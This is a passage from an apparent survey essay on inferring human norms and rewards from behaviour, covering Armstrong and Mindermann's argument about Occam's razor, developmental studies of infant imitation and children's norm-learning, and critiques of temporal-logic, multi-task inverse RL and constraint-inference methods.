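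Knowing the task reward T helps a designer little here. Armstrong and Mindermann don't treat this case, but their construction carries over. One possible explanation combines the planner that always returns π with the reward T and a norm reward N of zero. The learner already has T, so the description of this explanation only has to refer to T. The complexity of the explanation that the person has a task and no norms is therefore still within a constant of the simplest explanation's.

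### Reversing the norms

The degenerate pairs do not resemble a person, but Proposition 8 concerns a more lifelike rival, the negated pair −p and −R from the previous section. Its description is at most c bits longer than that of p and R. Negating twice restores the original pair, so neither description can be more than c bits longer than the other. For any rich and realistic account of the demonstrator, there is therefore an equally rich account in which the demonstrator has the opposite values.

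In the lawn example, the two accounts can have the same length. Suppose a program finds the route with the lowest total, counting 1 for each step and 3 more for crossing the grass. Going round totals 6 and crossing totals 7, so the program picks going round. The same program describes a sensible walker who respects a norm if the numbers are penalties, and the negated walker, who picks the least enjoyable route, if they are pleasures. A robot needs to know which reading is right, and no measure of length can distinguish them.

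A learner that knows T can exclude this walker, but not the planner that reverses only the norm, p′(R) = p(2T − R). Given T, one doubling and one subtraction convert the pair with T + N into the pair with T − N, or back again, so the complexities of these two pairs also differ by at most a constant. In some languages, the simpler formula would tip the balance towards the unreversed norm. But in a language that stores the task and the norm separately, the two programs differ by a single sign, because one planner maximises the task reward plus the norm reward and the other maximises the task reward minus the norm reward.

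The assumption that people tend to act in line with their norms would rule out the reversed accounts, and it takes only about one bit to state. But Occam's razor was appealing because it seemed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### How complicated are real motives?

Simplicity selects a degenerate pair only if the true pair is clearly longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is, but they state this only as a conjecture (Conjecture 9). They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They note that anyone who could define such a pair formally would probably have solved the problem already, so their case for the conjecture is mostly qualitative.

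Part of the case is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person has to give the strength of anchoring for that person and that purchase, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pure-habit pair needs none of these numbers, because with a reward of zero nothing can be a mistake and there is no bias to measure.

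Complexity in that sense is not quite enough, because the policy is also enormously complex. The true pair has to contain information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about what is rational in it. They cite a 1984 comparison by Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky of a famous puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People would probably disagree less if the policy determined the right pair in some simple way. They therefore seem to add information when they split a policy into a planner and a reward, drawing on things like their culture, their personality or the last argument they heard.

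Disagreement among observers is weaker evidence than it looks. People also disagreed for a long time about why the planets move as they do, and simple laws turned out to exist. Observers of human conduct also see only fragments of a policy, whereas the theorem assumes the learner has all of it. The studies do show that human judgement is not a fixed standard for a learner to match, so a designer who wants a learner to agree with people about what counts as a bias has to specify which people.

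Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer motives from behaviour and have not found one. Economists' best-known attempt, revealed preference, infers people's preferences from their choices by assuming that the choices are rational. This assumption is often an acceptable approximation, but it implies that people wanted every one of their failures.

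Armstrong later restated the case in terms of information in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Someone's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy, so a learner that has only the policy needs normative assumptions to supply the rest. This may be because a planner and a reward together determine both the policy π and a record B of how far each of the demonstrator's choices falls short of the best one. A program for the planner and reward can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for π and B together. Armstrong compared this with two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file has to be bigger unless the second picture follows from the first.

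The NIPS reviewer first called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, then raised the paper's score after finding Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation convincing. But nobody has proved the assumption, and the phrase "unless the second picture follows from the first" leaves room for an objection.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists also split what they see into two parts, the laws of nature L and the initial conditions C, which together produce the history of the world E:

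L(C) = E

This split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with the single law "and then E happens", or they could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. By the same reasoning as before, both versions are at most slightly longer than the shortest description of E. Both are also useless for questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Under the law "E happens", changing the initial conditions makes no difference, so the answer would be no. Yet most philosophers of science would not give up Occam's razor because of this, and Kokotajlo saw no more reason to give it up for motives.

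He also described how the razor might succeed. Suppose the shortest way to generate the demonstrator's policy π is to apply the true planner to the true reward. Then the shortest program for the pure-habit pair computes π that way and discards the planner and reward. A learner that tries programs in order of length will therefore reach the true pair first. Propositions 7 and 8 do not exclude this possibility.

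Kokotajlo thought the arguments for Conjecture 9 didn't rule out the true pair being the simplest either. The true pair can be very complex and still be the simplest pair that produces a very complex policy. Many pairs produce the same policy, so specifying any one of them takes more information than specifying the policy. That extra information therefore doesn't count against the true pair in particular. Physicists have not finished their search for laws either.

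Armstrong replied with the record of biases, B, and Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the point at issue. Their disagreement comes down to one quantity. Up to a small correction,

K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π*)

Here π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the number of further bits needed to get B from that program. The last term is close to zero if π* works by applying the true planner to the true reward, since B can then be computed from its parts, but it may be very large if π* works in some other way. Armstrong granted that there might be a short route from the policy to the biases, but took nobody having found one as evidence against it. This is rather weak evidence, because nobody has anything like the shortest program for a human being's behaviour to examine.

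On this point Kokotajlo seems to be right. Conjecture 9 is plausible, and it is open.

The comparison with physics is less convincing. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that laws of nature apply repeatedly. They take the state at one moment as input and give the state at the next as output, so physicists can observe the same laws acting on many different states. A planner takes a whole reward function as input, and the learner sees what the planner does with only one. Nobody can make the walker like grass and then see which way the walker goes. Demonstrations on tasks with known rewards would give the learner more inputs to study, provided that the same planner handles all of them.

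The two problems also differ in what remains to be done after all the data have been collected. The policy already covers every situation, including ones that never arise, so a learner with the pure-habit pair can answer any question about what the walker would do. Armstrong argued that this part of the problem resembles physics, and that dividing the policy into preferences and rationality is a further step. Kokotajlo replied that someone who knew every event in history would still want laws, to answer questions about what might have been. That is true, but a learner can answer such questions about conduct from the policy without dividing it. The policy does not determine which part of the conduct a robot should inherit.

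They disagreed about reversal as well. Kokotajlo said that any theory has an equivalent version in which two parts are reversed and the changes cancel, so if this were a problem for Occam's razor, it would be a problem everywhere. Armstrong thought the example illustrated that motives are different. A comparison with electric charge suggests why. Physicists call electrons negative and protons positive, but swapping the labels would change no prediction, because the signs always occur together in the equations. A robot, however, keeps the reward, discards the planner that was inferred with it, and acts on the reward with a much better planner of its own. If both parts were reversed, the errors no longer cancel, and the robot does the reverse of what the demonstrator wanted.

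### Caring about the poor

Kokotajlo offered a case in which simplicity seems to reveal a motive. Someone says that they care about the poor, but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. Perhaps they do care, and a separate bias explains each of these facts. Or perhaps they want other people, and themselves, to believe that they care. Both explanations fit the facts equally well, but the second is much simpler. Kokotajlo leaned towards concluding that the person doesn't care, which means using something like Occam's razor to infer a preference, though he allowed that someone might change his mind. Anyone who thinks that the first explanation may still be true would instead treat the case as a counterexample to the razor.

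A robot that learned from this person would need to know which motive the person has. A good assistant would find more effective charities for someone who cares, but charities that print donors' names prominently for someone who wants to seem caring.

Which explanation is shorter depends on what else the learner has to explain. If the same person is bad with numbers, puts off paying bills and buys whatever the neighbours buy, then any description of the person already includes those weaknesses. Applying them to charity adds hardly anything to the description, so the caring explanation becomes about as short as the cynical one. A preference for simplicity is useful here because it makes the learner explain all of the person's behaviour with one set of biases instead of inventing a new bias for each puzzling act.

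A preference for simple explanations helps much less in the lawn example. Both readings need a reference to grass and a number, which is the penalty in the norm reading and, in the bias reading, the factor by which the walker exaggerates the unpleasantness of wet feet. Any difference in length depends on how compactly the language expresses values and beliefs. If the walker also avoided puddles and wet benches, simplicity would favour the bias reading, because a single fear of damp would explain all of these facts. But most social norms concern one kind of place or occasion, and for those the learner may never see such additional facts.

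Participants in the exchange had deeper doubts about the razor. One argued that if N different pairs have about the same length as the true one, the chance that the true one is also the shortest is only about 1 in N. Kokotajlo replied that a search by length is not a random draw, because most rivals are the true theory with an added twist that makes them longer. The same participant would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drives what they do. Kokotajlo came close to agreeing, since he suspected that the shortest program for a person would have many components and would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and comparing program lengths would not settle that debate. This objection seems to deserve more weight than Conjecture 9, because it applies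 even if the razor finds the right program.

Armstrong acknowledged that two bits of extra information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he worried about the pairs that would take their place. Some people had suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. This requirement excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures, such as a walker who acts out of pure habit on weekdays and has a rule for everything at weekends. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one part with almost no complexity. Armstrong thought that a designer who excluded every unwanted mixture would have more or less specified the right pair by hand.

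He was more hopeful about getting the information from existing research. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that for an AI that already understands human concepts, "take this collection of psychology research as roughly true" might be a sufficient assumption. When a commenter asked whether that would lead to the right assumptions, the answer was no, though it would probably come closer than other approaches.

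### Counting the time as well

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so an implausible explanation can count as simple. Kokotajlo imagined a program that simulates a simple universe until its inhabitants write out somebody's entire policy, and then copies what they wrote. The program could be short, but it would take an extremely long time to run, and no human brain works like that. He thought that a *speed prior*, which also penalises running time, might suit finite minds better.

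Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity. Both add the length of the planner's program to the length of the reward's program. One then adds the running time, and the other adds its logarithm.

Pure habit adds no more complexity than before, because its planner never uses the reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy alone. A rule for everything seems slower, because its planner has to score every available action and each score requires another run of the policy, so ten possible actions would take ten runs. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by giving the planner access to the reward's program instead of only its outputs. The planner can then detect that the program is a wrapper around π, run π once and return the answer. The same shortcut works for pure defiance. Their Proposition 10, for which they only sketch a proof, therefore extends the result to both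 measures, but for the two pairs that use a reward it assumes the planner has this access.

As with plain length, this puts the degenerate pairs near the minimum without showing that the true pair is far from it. A speed prior might even make norms harder to detect. A driver who brakes at every red light without thinking needs less computation than one who weighs the delay against the rule each time, so other things being equal, a prior that counts time favours habit as the explanation.

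### What infants seem to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about each other's motives because they share priors. If so, those priors may appear early in life, and psychologists have looked for them in children too young to have had much instruction.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. For 14 infants, the adult pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket round herself. For the other 13, her hands were free. When the infants were given the box a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. Infants in both groups also pressed the light with their hands, so those who copied the forehead action knew the easier way.

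The three researchers explained this by a principle of rational action, the expectation that people use the most efficient means available to reach their goals. A woman whose hands are full has an obvious reason to use her head. If her hands are free, she must have some other reason, so using the head may be worth trying. The infants assume that the woman plans competently, and they attribute to the reward any effort that the situation doesn't explain. An observer who infers a norm from the walker's detour reasons the same way, because there is no fence round the lawn to explain it.

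Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suggested a more mundane explanation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. An adult wrapped up to the neck in a blanket looks strange, and infants staring at the blanket may miss what she does with her head. The researchers repeated the original experiment and got a similar result: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. For another 15 infants, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet. These infants had even more opportunity to notice that she couldn't use her hands, so on the rational account they should rarely have copied her, but 11 of the 15 did.

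The converse test gave a less clear result. With the adult's hands free and two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate that did not differ significantly from that of either original group. Beisert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings rule out the rational account. Groups of 15 are small for such a strong conclusion, although the blanket result is hard to explain any other way.

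Other studies have not settled the question, and the infants' motives have turned out to be nearly as hard to infer from their behaviour as the walker's. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 10 of 20 children copied the head touch after seeing an adult whose hands were covered, and 4 of 10 after seeing one whose hands were visible. This difference is the opposite of what the rational account predicts. It was not significant, but with only 10 children in one group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Another proposal is that infants copy when the adult's posture matches their own, since they need their hands on the table to lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results behind this proposal have other explanations too.

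### A norm from a single act

Older children can protest, which gives experimenters more evidence. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each. An adult took some objects out of a bag and did something pointless with them, such as using a piece of wood to push another object across the table. A puppet that had supposedly been asleep then came back and got the same result in a different way. The researchers counted how many times in four trials the child objected, corrected the puppet or told on it.

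In one group, the adult caught the child's eye and demonstrated the action to them. In another, a stranger at the next table performed the action on purpose without addressing the child. In the last, the stranger made the same movement by accident and said "Oops!" In the second experiment, the researchers removed any hint that the objects had a proper use. The adult took crumpled paper, bark and other junk out of a rubbish bag, looked puzzled and laughed.

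| What the child saw | Mean protests out of 4, objects from the adult's bag | Mean protests out of 4, junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger acting on purpose | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger acting by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested about as often after watching a stranger act on purpose as after a demonstration, and significantly less after an accident. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see someone do something and infer that everyone ought to do it that way. The accident group is the most informative here. These children saw the same movement and result, but the stranger wasn't looking at the object and plainly hadn't meant to move it. They seldom objected when the puppet later used a different method, so they seem to have attributed the movement to a slip in the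 planner rather than a rule in the norm reward.

Even after a demonstration, the average child protested in fewer than half of the trials. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to protest, and they don't claim that children see a norm in every intentional act. They also counted children as protesting if they said "Not like this!" or showed the puppet the first method, without using a word such as "should" or "wrong".

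*Rethinking Norm Psychology* disputes that the children had a norm in mind. It favours an account in which the puppet did something unexpected, and the child found this unpleasant and feared missing out on approval. The child had also already learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what other people do. So the protest might express a norm or just a dislike of surprises. Familiarity alone doesn't explain how the accident group behaved, since they had seen the movement just as often, although children may well pay less attention to accidents. The article proposes making the puppet's two actions equally familiar, which would help distinguish the explanations.

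Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) found that children also protested when a newcomer broke norms the children had created themselves. How much the children had worked together to create the norms seemed to make no difference. Children did this at a younger age than researchers had thought, around when they start to enforce norms they attribute to adults.

If Schmidt and colleagues have interpreted the protests correctly, three-year-olds have a strong prior in favour of norms. In this experiment the prior was wrong, because the adult was playing with rubbish and followed no rule. A learner with the same prior would make the same mistake, so its agreement with the children would not be evidence that the prior is true. Similarly, ten people who assume that deliberate acts follow rules will all report a rule about the lawn, whether or not the walker is following one.

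A mistaken belief in a social norm can become true, though, because a norm depends partly on what people expect of each other. If the ten observers start to frown at anyone who crosses the grass, the next newcomer will face a real norm, even if the first walker avoided the grass only to keep their socks dry.

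## What existing methods of learning norms assume about the demonstrator

Any method that returns a norm after watching someone must contain a premise about that person's rationality, because the conduct alone fits every norm. Authors rarely state the premise as such. It may sit in a formula for how likely a path is, or in the choice of whom to compare the demonstrator with. Four questions help to find it:

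1. What planner does the method fix?
2. What does the learner know about the task?
3. What form may a norm take?
4. If all demonstrators shared a bias or a habit, and there was no norm, what would the method return?

Anyone can answer the last question on paper by working out what follows if everyone in town, like the walker, goes round the lawn because they exaggerate how unpleasant wet grass is. The methods below learn from conduct alone, without the sanctions that were available to the models Li and colleagues tested.

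### Norms as formulas about time

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) expresses norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". The rule about the lawn becomes "always (not on grass)". The method itself comes from *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017).

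People break rules, so the method needs a measure of how badly a path breaks a formula φ. The *violation cost* counts the fewest time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the path to satisfy φ, with later steps counting less:

Viol(φ) = min over D of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in D

Here D is a set of deleted steps, and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.9 and a walker is on the grass at steps 1 and 2, the violation cost of "always: not on grass" is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The violation cost is 0 for a walker who goes around the grass.

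A low violation cost is not enough, since nobody can violate an empty formula such as "always: true". The method therefore subtracts the violation cost of a random policy, which picks any available action with equal probability:

Score(φ) = Viol(φ) for the demonstrator − Viol(φ) for the random policy

The score is strongly negative for a formula that the demonstrator satisfies but an agent acting at random would violate. The method also prefers formulas with fewer symbols. These two aims can conflict, so the search returns every formula that no other formula beats on both, and the designer has to choose among them.

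Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this method on a simulated vacuum cleaner whose rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. All 20 runs returned "always: the room is clean" and "always: eventually the room is clean", and none returned the actual rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the shorter formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same actions. But most people would call a clean room the robot's task. Because the method leaves out rewards, it has no separate way to represent the task and expresses goals and norms in the same language.

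The planner is a demonstrator who tries to keep the violation cost low, but another of their tests shows that assuming this isn't quite enough. In that test, the demonstrator kept trying for a good outcome, though each attempt had only a 1% chance of producing it. When the score depended on the actual outcomes, most runs returned "always: false", a rule that nobody can keep. When it depended on the expected outcomes of the chosen actions, all 20 runs found "always: good". This version works because it assumes that the demonstrator knows the odds, which isn't true of a walker with false beliefs about the grass.

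#### The care robot

In the 2018 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues argue that ordinary rewards cannot express many norms. They simulated a robot that should give care if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent. On each step the patient gave consent with probability 0.1, withdrew it with probability 0.1, and otherwise gave no signal. A demonstrator that knew the norm produced 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them. In each of 500 trials, a robot acting on the inferred reward gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care on 30% to 70% of steps.

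Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this to memory. Most steps have no signal, so the right action depends on an earlier signal that the state doesn't include. They grant that adding the patient's current preference to the state would work, but argue that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past a norm will depend on, since knowing that is almost the same as knowing the norm. Designers also can't put the entire past into the state, because then no state would ever occur twice. Norm inference avoids the problem by building the memory that each candidate formula needs.

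The argument is good, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. The state did record whether the robot had given care on the previous step. A robot that obeys each signal and otherwise repeats its last action follows this norm perfectly, with no other memory. The learner failed because its reward assigned one number to each of the six states and ignored the action. The robot's actions don't change the chance of the next signal, so under a reward of this kind the robot should give care in every state, give it in none, or be indifferent in all of them. Always giving care and never giving it are each wrong about half the time, which fits the reported range. A reward that depends on both state and action, as the norm reward N does, could have expressed the norm.

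The experiment also doesn't compare the two methods directly. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could in principle find the consent rule, but that finding such a complex formula would take a long time.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested norm inference on a demonstrator without norms. Each cell of a 4×4 grid had a random reward, and the demonstrator collected as much as it could. Over 50 trials, the method turned the demonstrations into formulas, and in many cases a robot that followed them earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it does. The formulas predicted well, but the method found norms in a demonstrator that had none, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a norm exists.

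It would do the same with the town of people who dislike wet grass. They keep off the lawn and a random wanderer doesn't, so "always: not on grass" gets a good score. The formula would score equally well if they went round the lawn out of shared habit. Comparison with a random policy rules out only the formulas that random wandering would also satisfy.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with uncertain demonstrations, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses queries to distinguish between candidate formulas. These queries can show whether a rule covers the whole lawn or only half of it. Either formula would still describe conduct that a norm or a bias could have produced.

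### One reward shared by many tasks

Glazer and colleagues use the split R = T + N, where the task reward T(k) is known for each task k and a single unknown N applies to all tasks.

Their algorithm trains one imitating policy for each task, along with a *discriminator* that guesses whether a given step came from the expert or the imitator. The discriminator's estimate that the expert took the step is

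D = exp(f + T(k)) / (exp(f + T(k)) + π(k))

where π(k) is the probability that the imitator would take that action, and f is a neural network that stands in for N. All tasks share the same f. The algorithm picks a task, lets the imitator act, adjusts f so that the discriminator guesses better, and then adjusts the imitator to earn more of T(k) + f. Then it moves on to the next task.

The formula for D implicitly assumes a planner. The discriminator does best when exp(f + T(k)) equals the probability that the expert takes the action. This assumes that the more often the expert takes an action, the more rewarding it is, which is a form of Boltzmann rationality. Whatever the known task reward doesn't explain goes into f. The assumption was safe in the experiments because the experts were simulated robot arms that Glazer and colleagues had successfully trained on both parts of the reward.

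With a single task, the method imitated the expert well but learned a nearly useless reward. One arm had to reach past a wall while moving at a set speed. The imitator learned the right speed, but a new arm trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even with the same wall and target. The correlation between the learned and the true shared reward was only 0.18.

Training on several different tasks raised the correlation to 0.88 on an unseen task. For a second shared reward, based on the size of the arm's movement commands, the correlation was 0.81. New arms moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for arms that had only the task reward. Knowing the task rewards also helped. A variant that had to learn the whole reward for each task reached a speed of only 0.11 and completed about two thirds of its attempts, even though it had seen demonstrations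 of the test task.

Varied tasks help because a single f has to fit all of them. An arm that reaches past a wall spends much of its time in certain positions near the wall, and if f only has to fit that task, it can reward those positions. Once the demonstrations also include closing drawers and pressing buttons, that reward no longer fits, and f has to depend on what the tasks have in common.

A bias that the expert has on every task is also something the tasks have in common. Suppose that a walker has no norm but imagines each grass step as three times as bad as it is. On every errand, this walker picks the same route as a sensible walker with a norm penalty of 2 per grass step:

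p_biased(T(k)) = p_sensible(T(k) + N), where N = −2 for each step on grass

This holds for every task k, so a thousand errands across a thousand lawns fit the false norm as well as one errand does. More tasks only make the learner more confident in it. The same is true of a habit whose trigger is present on every task, as red lights are on most car journeys. But the learner would tend to discount a habit as a quirk if it were tied to one lawn.

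Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already split the reward into a known part specific to each task and an unknown part that belongs to the person and stays the same across tasks. They proved that a learner that can choose the tasks can determine the unknown part to any desired accuracy. The learner raises or lowers the task reward of a place, observes whether the person stays or leaves, and halves the remaining uncertainty each time. The proof assumes that the person acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards on every task. The same procedure would converge just as quickly on −2 per grass step if it were applied to the biased walker.

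*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes soft-optimal behaviour on every task, which is roughly equivalent to Boltzmann rationality. Its main advance is speed. With 128 tasks, its method ran up to 13 times faster than one that handled them one by one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) changes the planner. Its method learns from several imperfect people without a probabilistic model of their errors. For each person, it finds all the rewards that fit the person's conduct given how far from optimal that person is, and then keeps the rewards that fit everyone. In the lawn example, going round wastes 2 steps if there is no norm, so a learner that allows for a loss of 2 would keep "no norm" among the possibilities. If it allowed for a loss of only 1, it would rule that out and infer a penalty. This seems a more honest way to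 handle the example, because the assumption about rationality is a single number that a designer can see and argue about.

### How a detour becomes a prohibition

Methods of *constraint inference* compare the demonstrator with someone who does the same task efficiently and is free to do anything, so the learner usually has to know the task reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generated paths with a lower cost than the demonstrated ones and called them "lower cost, and thus unsafe". This inference assumes the demonstrator is rational enough to have taken a lower-cost path if it were safe.

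Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. A constraint C forbids certain places, actions or features. Among the paths that C permits, the demonstrator takes each path ξ with probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(T(ξ)) / Z(C)

T(ξ) is the known task reward of the path, with β already included in its scale, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(T) over all permitted paths. Adding a constraint that the demonstrator never broke doesn't change the numerator but makes Z(C) smaller, so the observed path becomes more probable. The best constraint is the one that forbids the untaken paths with the highest total probability.

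In the lawn example, T is −6 for going round and −4 for crossing. Without a constraint, the probability of going round on a given morning is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 12%, and the probability of doing so ten mornings in a row is less than one in a billion. If the grass is forbidden, only one route is left and the probability is 1, so the learner infers that the grass is forbidden. The fear of wet socks or the habit left over from an old fence would also explain the ten mornings, but the learner can't infer either one because its planner is fixed and it can change only C.

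By the same logic, forbidding every place that nobody visited would make the demonstrations most probable. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the fit improves too little. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but also marked three places outside it as forbidden. They had first learned the task reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so any existing tendency to drift to one side would be attributed to T rather than C. Doing the same for a social norm would require recordings from before the norm existed.

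The method can also miss norms that exist, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. The walker who crosses the grass on 3 mornings in 30 would make a ban on crossing it impossible to learn. People occasionally break most social norms. Some later methods use soft constraints, which allow exceptions by limiting the average amount of violation.

Others kept most of the original model. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps its planner and its assumption that all sets of constraints are equally likely beforehand. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, cover environments where chance affects the outcome, and estimate the demonstrator's risk tolerance together with the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists 18 methods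 in this field. The survey represents human limits by adding randomness to otherwise optimal choices, which accounts for a walker's occasional slips but not for constant exaggeration.

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer constraints from demonstrations of several tasks. They reason that if the best policy for the task reward does something the expert doesn't, that behavior is probably forbidden. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot learned the walls of a maze from experts who had avoided them. With only one route to learn from, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but with all ten routes it recovered approximately the right maze.

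Kim and colleagues also prove that, with enough training, the learned policy earns at least as much task reward as the expert and is about as safe, even if the expert is not optimal. This helps with safety, but it doesn't show that the learned constraint is the true one, since a robot that avoids lawns for no reason is still safe. Their guarantee of recovering the true constraint requires optimal experts and as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. They tested imperfect experts only by adding random noise to each action, which gives little evidence about errors that always go in the same direction.

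Recent work has mostly relaxed assumptions other than demonstrator rationality. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the problem as finding the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) generates the demonstrations that would be most informative instead of relying on existing ones.

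*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses safe demonstrations to learn how actions change the environment. It then simulates nearby paths that would have earned more reward and trains the constraint on them as examples of what is not allowed. The method never has to observe a violation, which is valuable when violations are dangerous. But it assumes that the demonstrator would have taken a higher-reward path if that path had been allowed. If people in a town avoided lawns only because they dislike wet grass, the method would generate many short cuts across lawns and label them all as forbidden.

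Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the reward is known and let demonstrators want different things. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled paths into groups, learns what each group prefers, and looks for constraints that all groups share. Given 10 paths through a 6×6 grid by an expert that liked grass and 10 by an expert that liked rocks, it correctly inferred that water was forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither expert had happened to visit. Like Tan and Ong's method, it treats something as a rule only if people share it. This protects against mistaking one person's dislike of wet grass for a norm, but if everyone disliked wet grass, the method could still make that mistake.

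### Learning from success and failure

The questions also apply to methods outside these families. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, argue that demonstrations alone cannot fully reveal norms, and they compare successful interactions with failed ones. They recorded 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player steers a pedestrian and another steers a vehicle across the same junction. The first player to cross gets a bonus, and players lose points for changing speed. If they collide, the vehicle player loses 100 points and the pedestrian player loses 150.

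High-scoring pairs had three things in common: it became clear early who would go first, one player pressed on while the other gave way, and the player with the advantage usually had priority. Yang and colleagues treat these as principles underlying human social norms. Although they don't assume that people maximise their own reward, they use the score in place of a planner and count whatever distinguishes high-scoring pairs as normative.

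Even when both players started from equal positions, the vehicle tended to go first. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the unequal collision penalties and include it in the principle about advantage. It could equally come from ordinary self-interest, which belongs in the task reward, or from a habit players brought from real streets. An AI system built on the three principles scored 43% higher than pairs of humans did, which shows that the principles are useful for playing the game but not that the players were following them as norms.

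| Method | Planner | Known of the task | Form of a norm | What a shared bias or habit becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic (Kasenberg and colleagues) | Tries to keep violations low and knows the odds | How actions change the world, but no task reward | A formula, preferably short | A formula that looks like a norm |
| Shared reward (Glazer and colleagues) | More rewarding actions are more likely | The reward of each task | A reward that is the same on every task | Part of the shared reward |
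| Constraint inference (Scobee and Sastry and successors) | Close to optimal, with random errors at most | Usually the full task reward | A ban on places, actions or features | A ban on whatever people avoid |
| Success and failure (Yang and colleagues) | None, but a high score marks good conduct | The scoring rule | Measurable principles of interaction | Part of a principle, if high-scoring pairs show it |

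## What a wrong assumption about rationality costs, and whether it can be learned

No planner simple enough to compute with describes people exactly. A slightly wrong planner sometimes leads to only a slightly wrong norm, which a designer could accept, but nobody can guarantee this in general.

### A norm that explains impatience

A block of flats has 100 vegetable beds, one for each tenant. Seeds and compost cost a tenant 6 in April, and the vegetables are worth 10 in September, so a tenant who plants gains 4. No norm applies to the beds.

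Whenever the tenants make a decision, they overweight the present by counting everything that happens later at half its value. In April, planting therefore looks worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. If the tenants are Boltzmann-rational about these distorted values, with β = 1, about 27 of the 100 will plant.

Suppose a learner is given the task reward and the correct β but assumes that the tenants are patient. In its model, planting is worth 4 − c, where c is the norm penalty for planting. To match the observed frequency, 4 − c must equal −1, so the learner infers a penalty of 5. A robot gardener that follows this norm will leave the beds bare, and each tenant will lose 4 by the standards they hold in every month except April.

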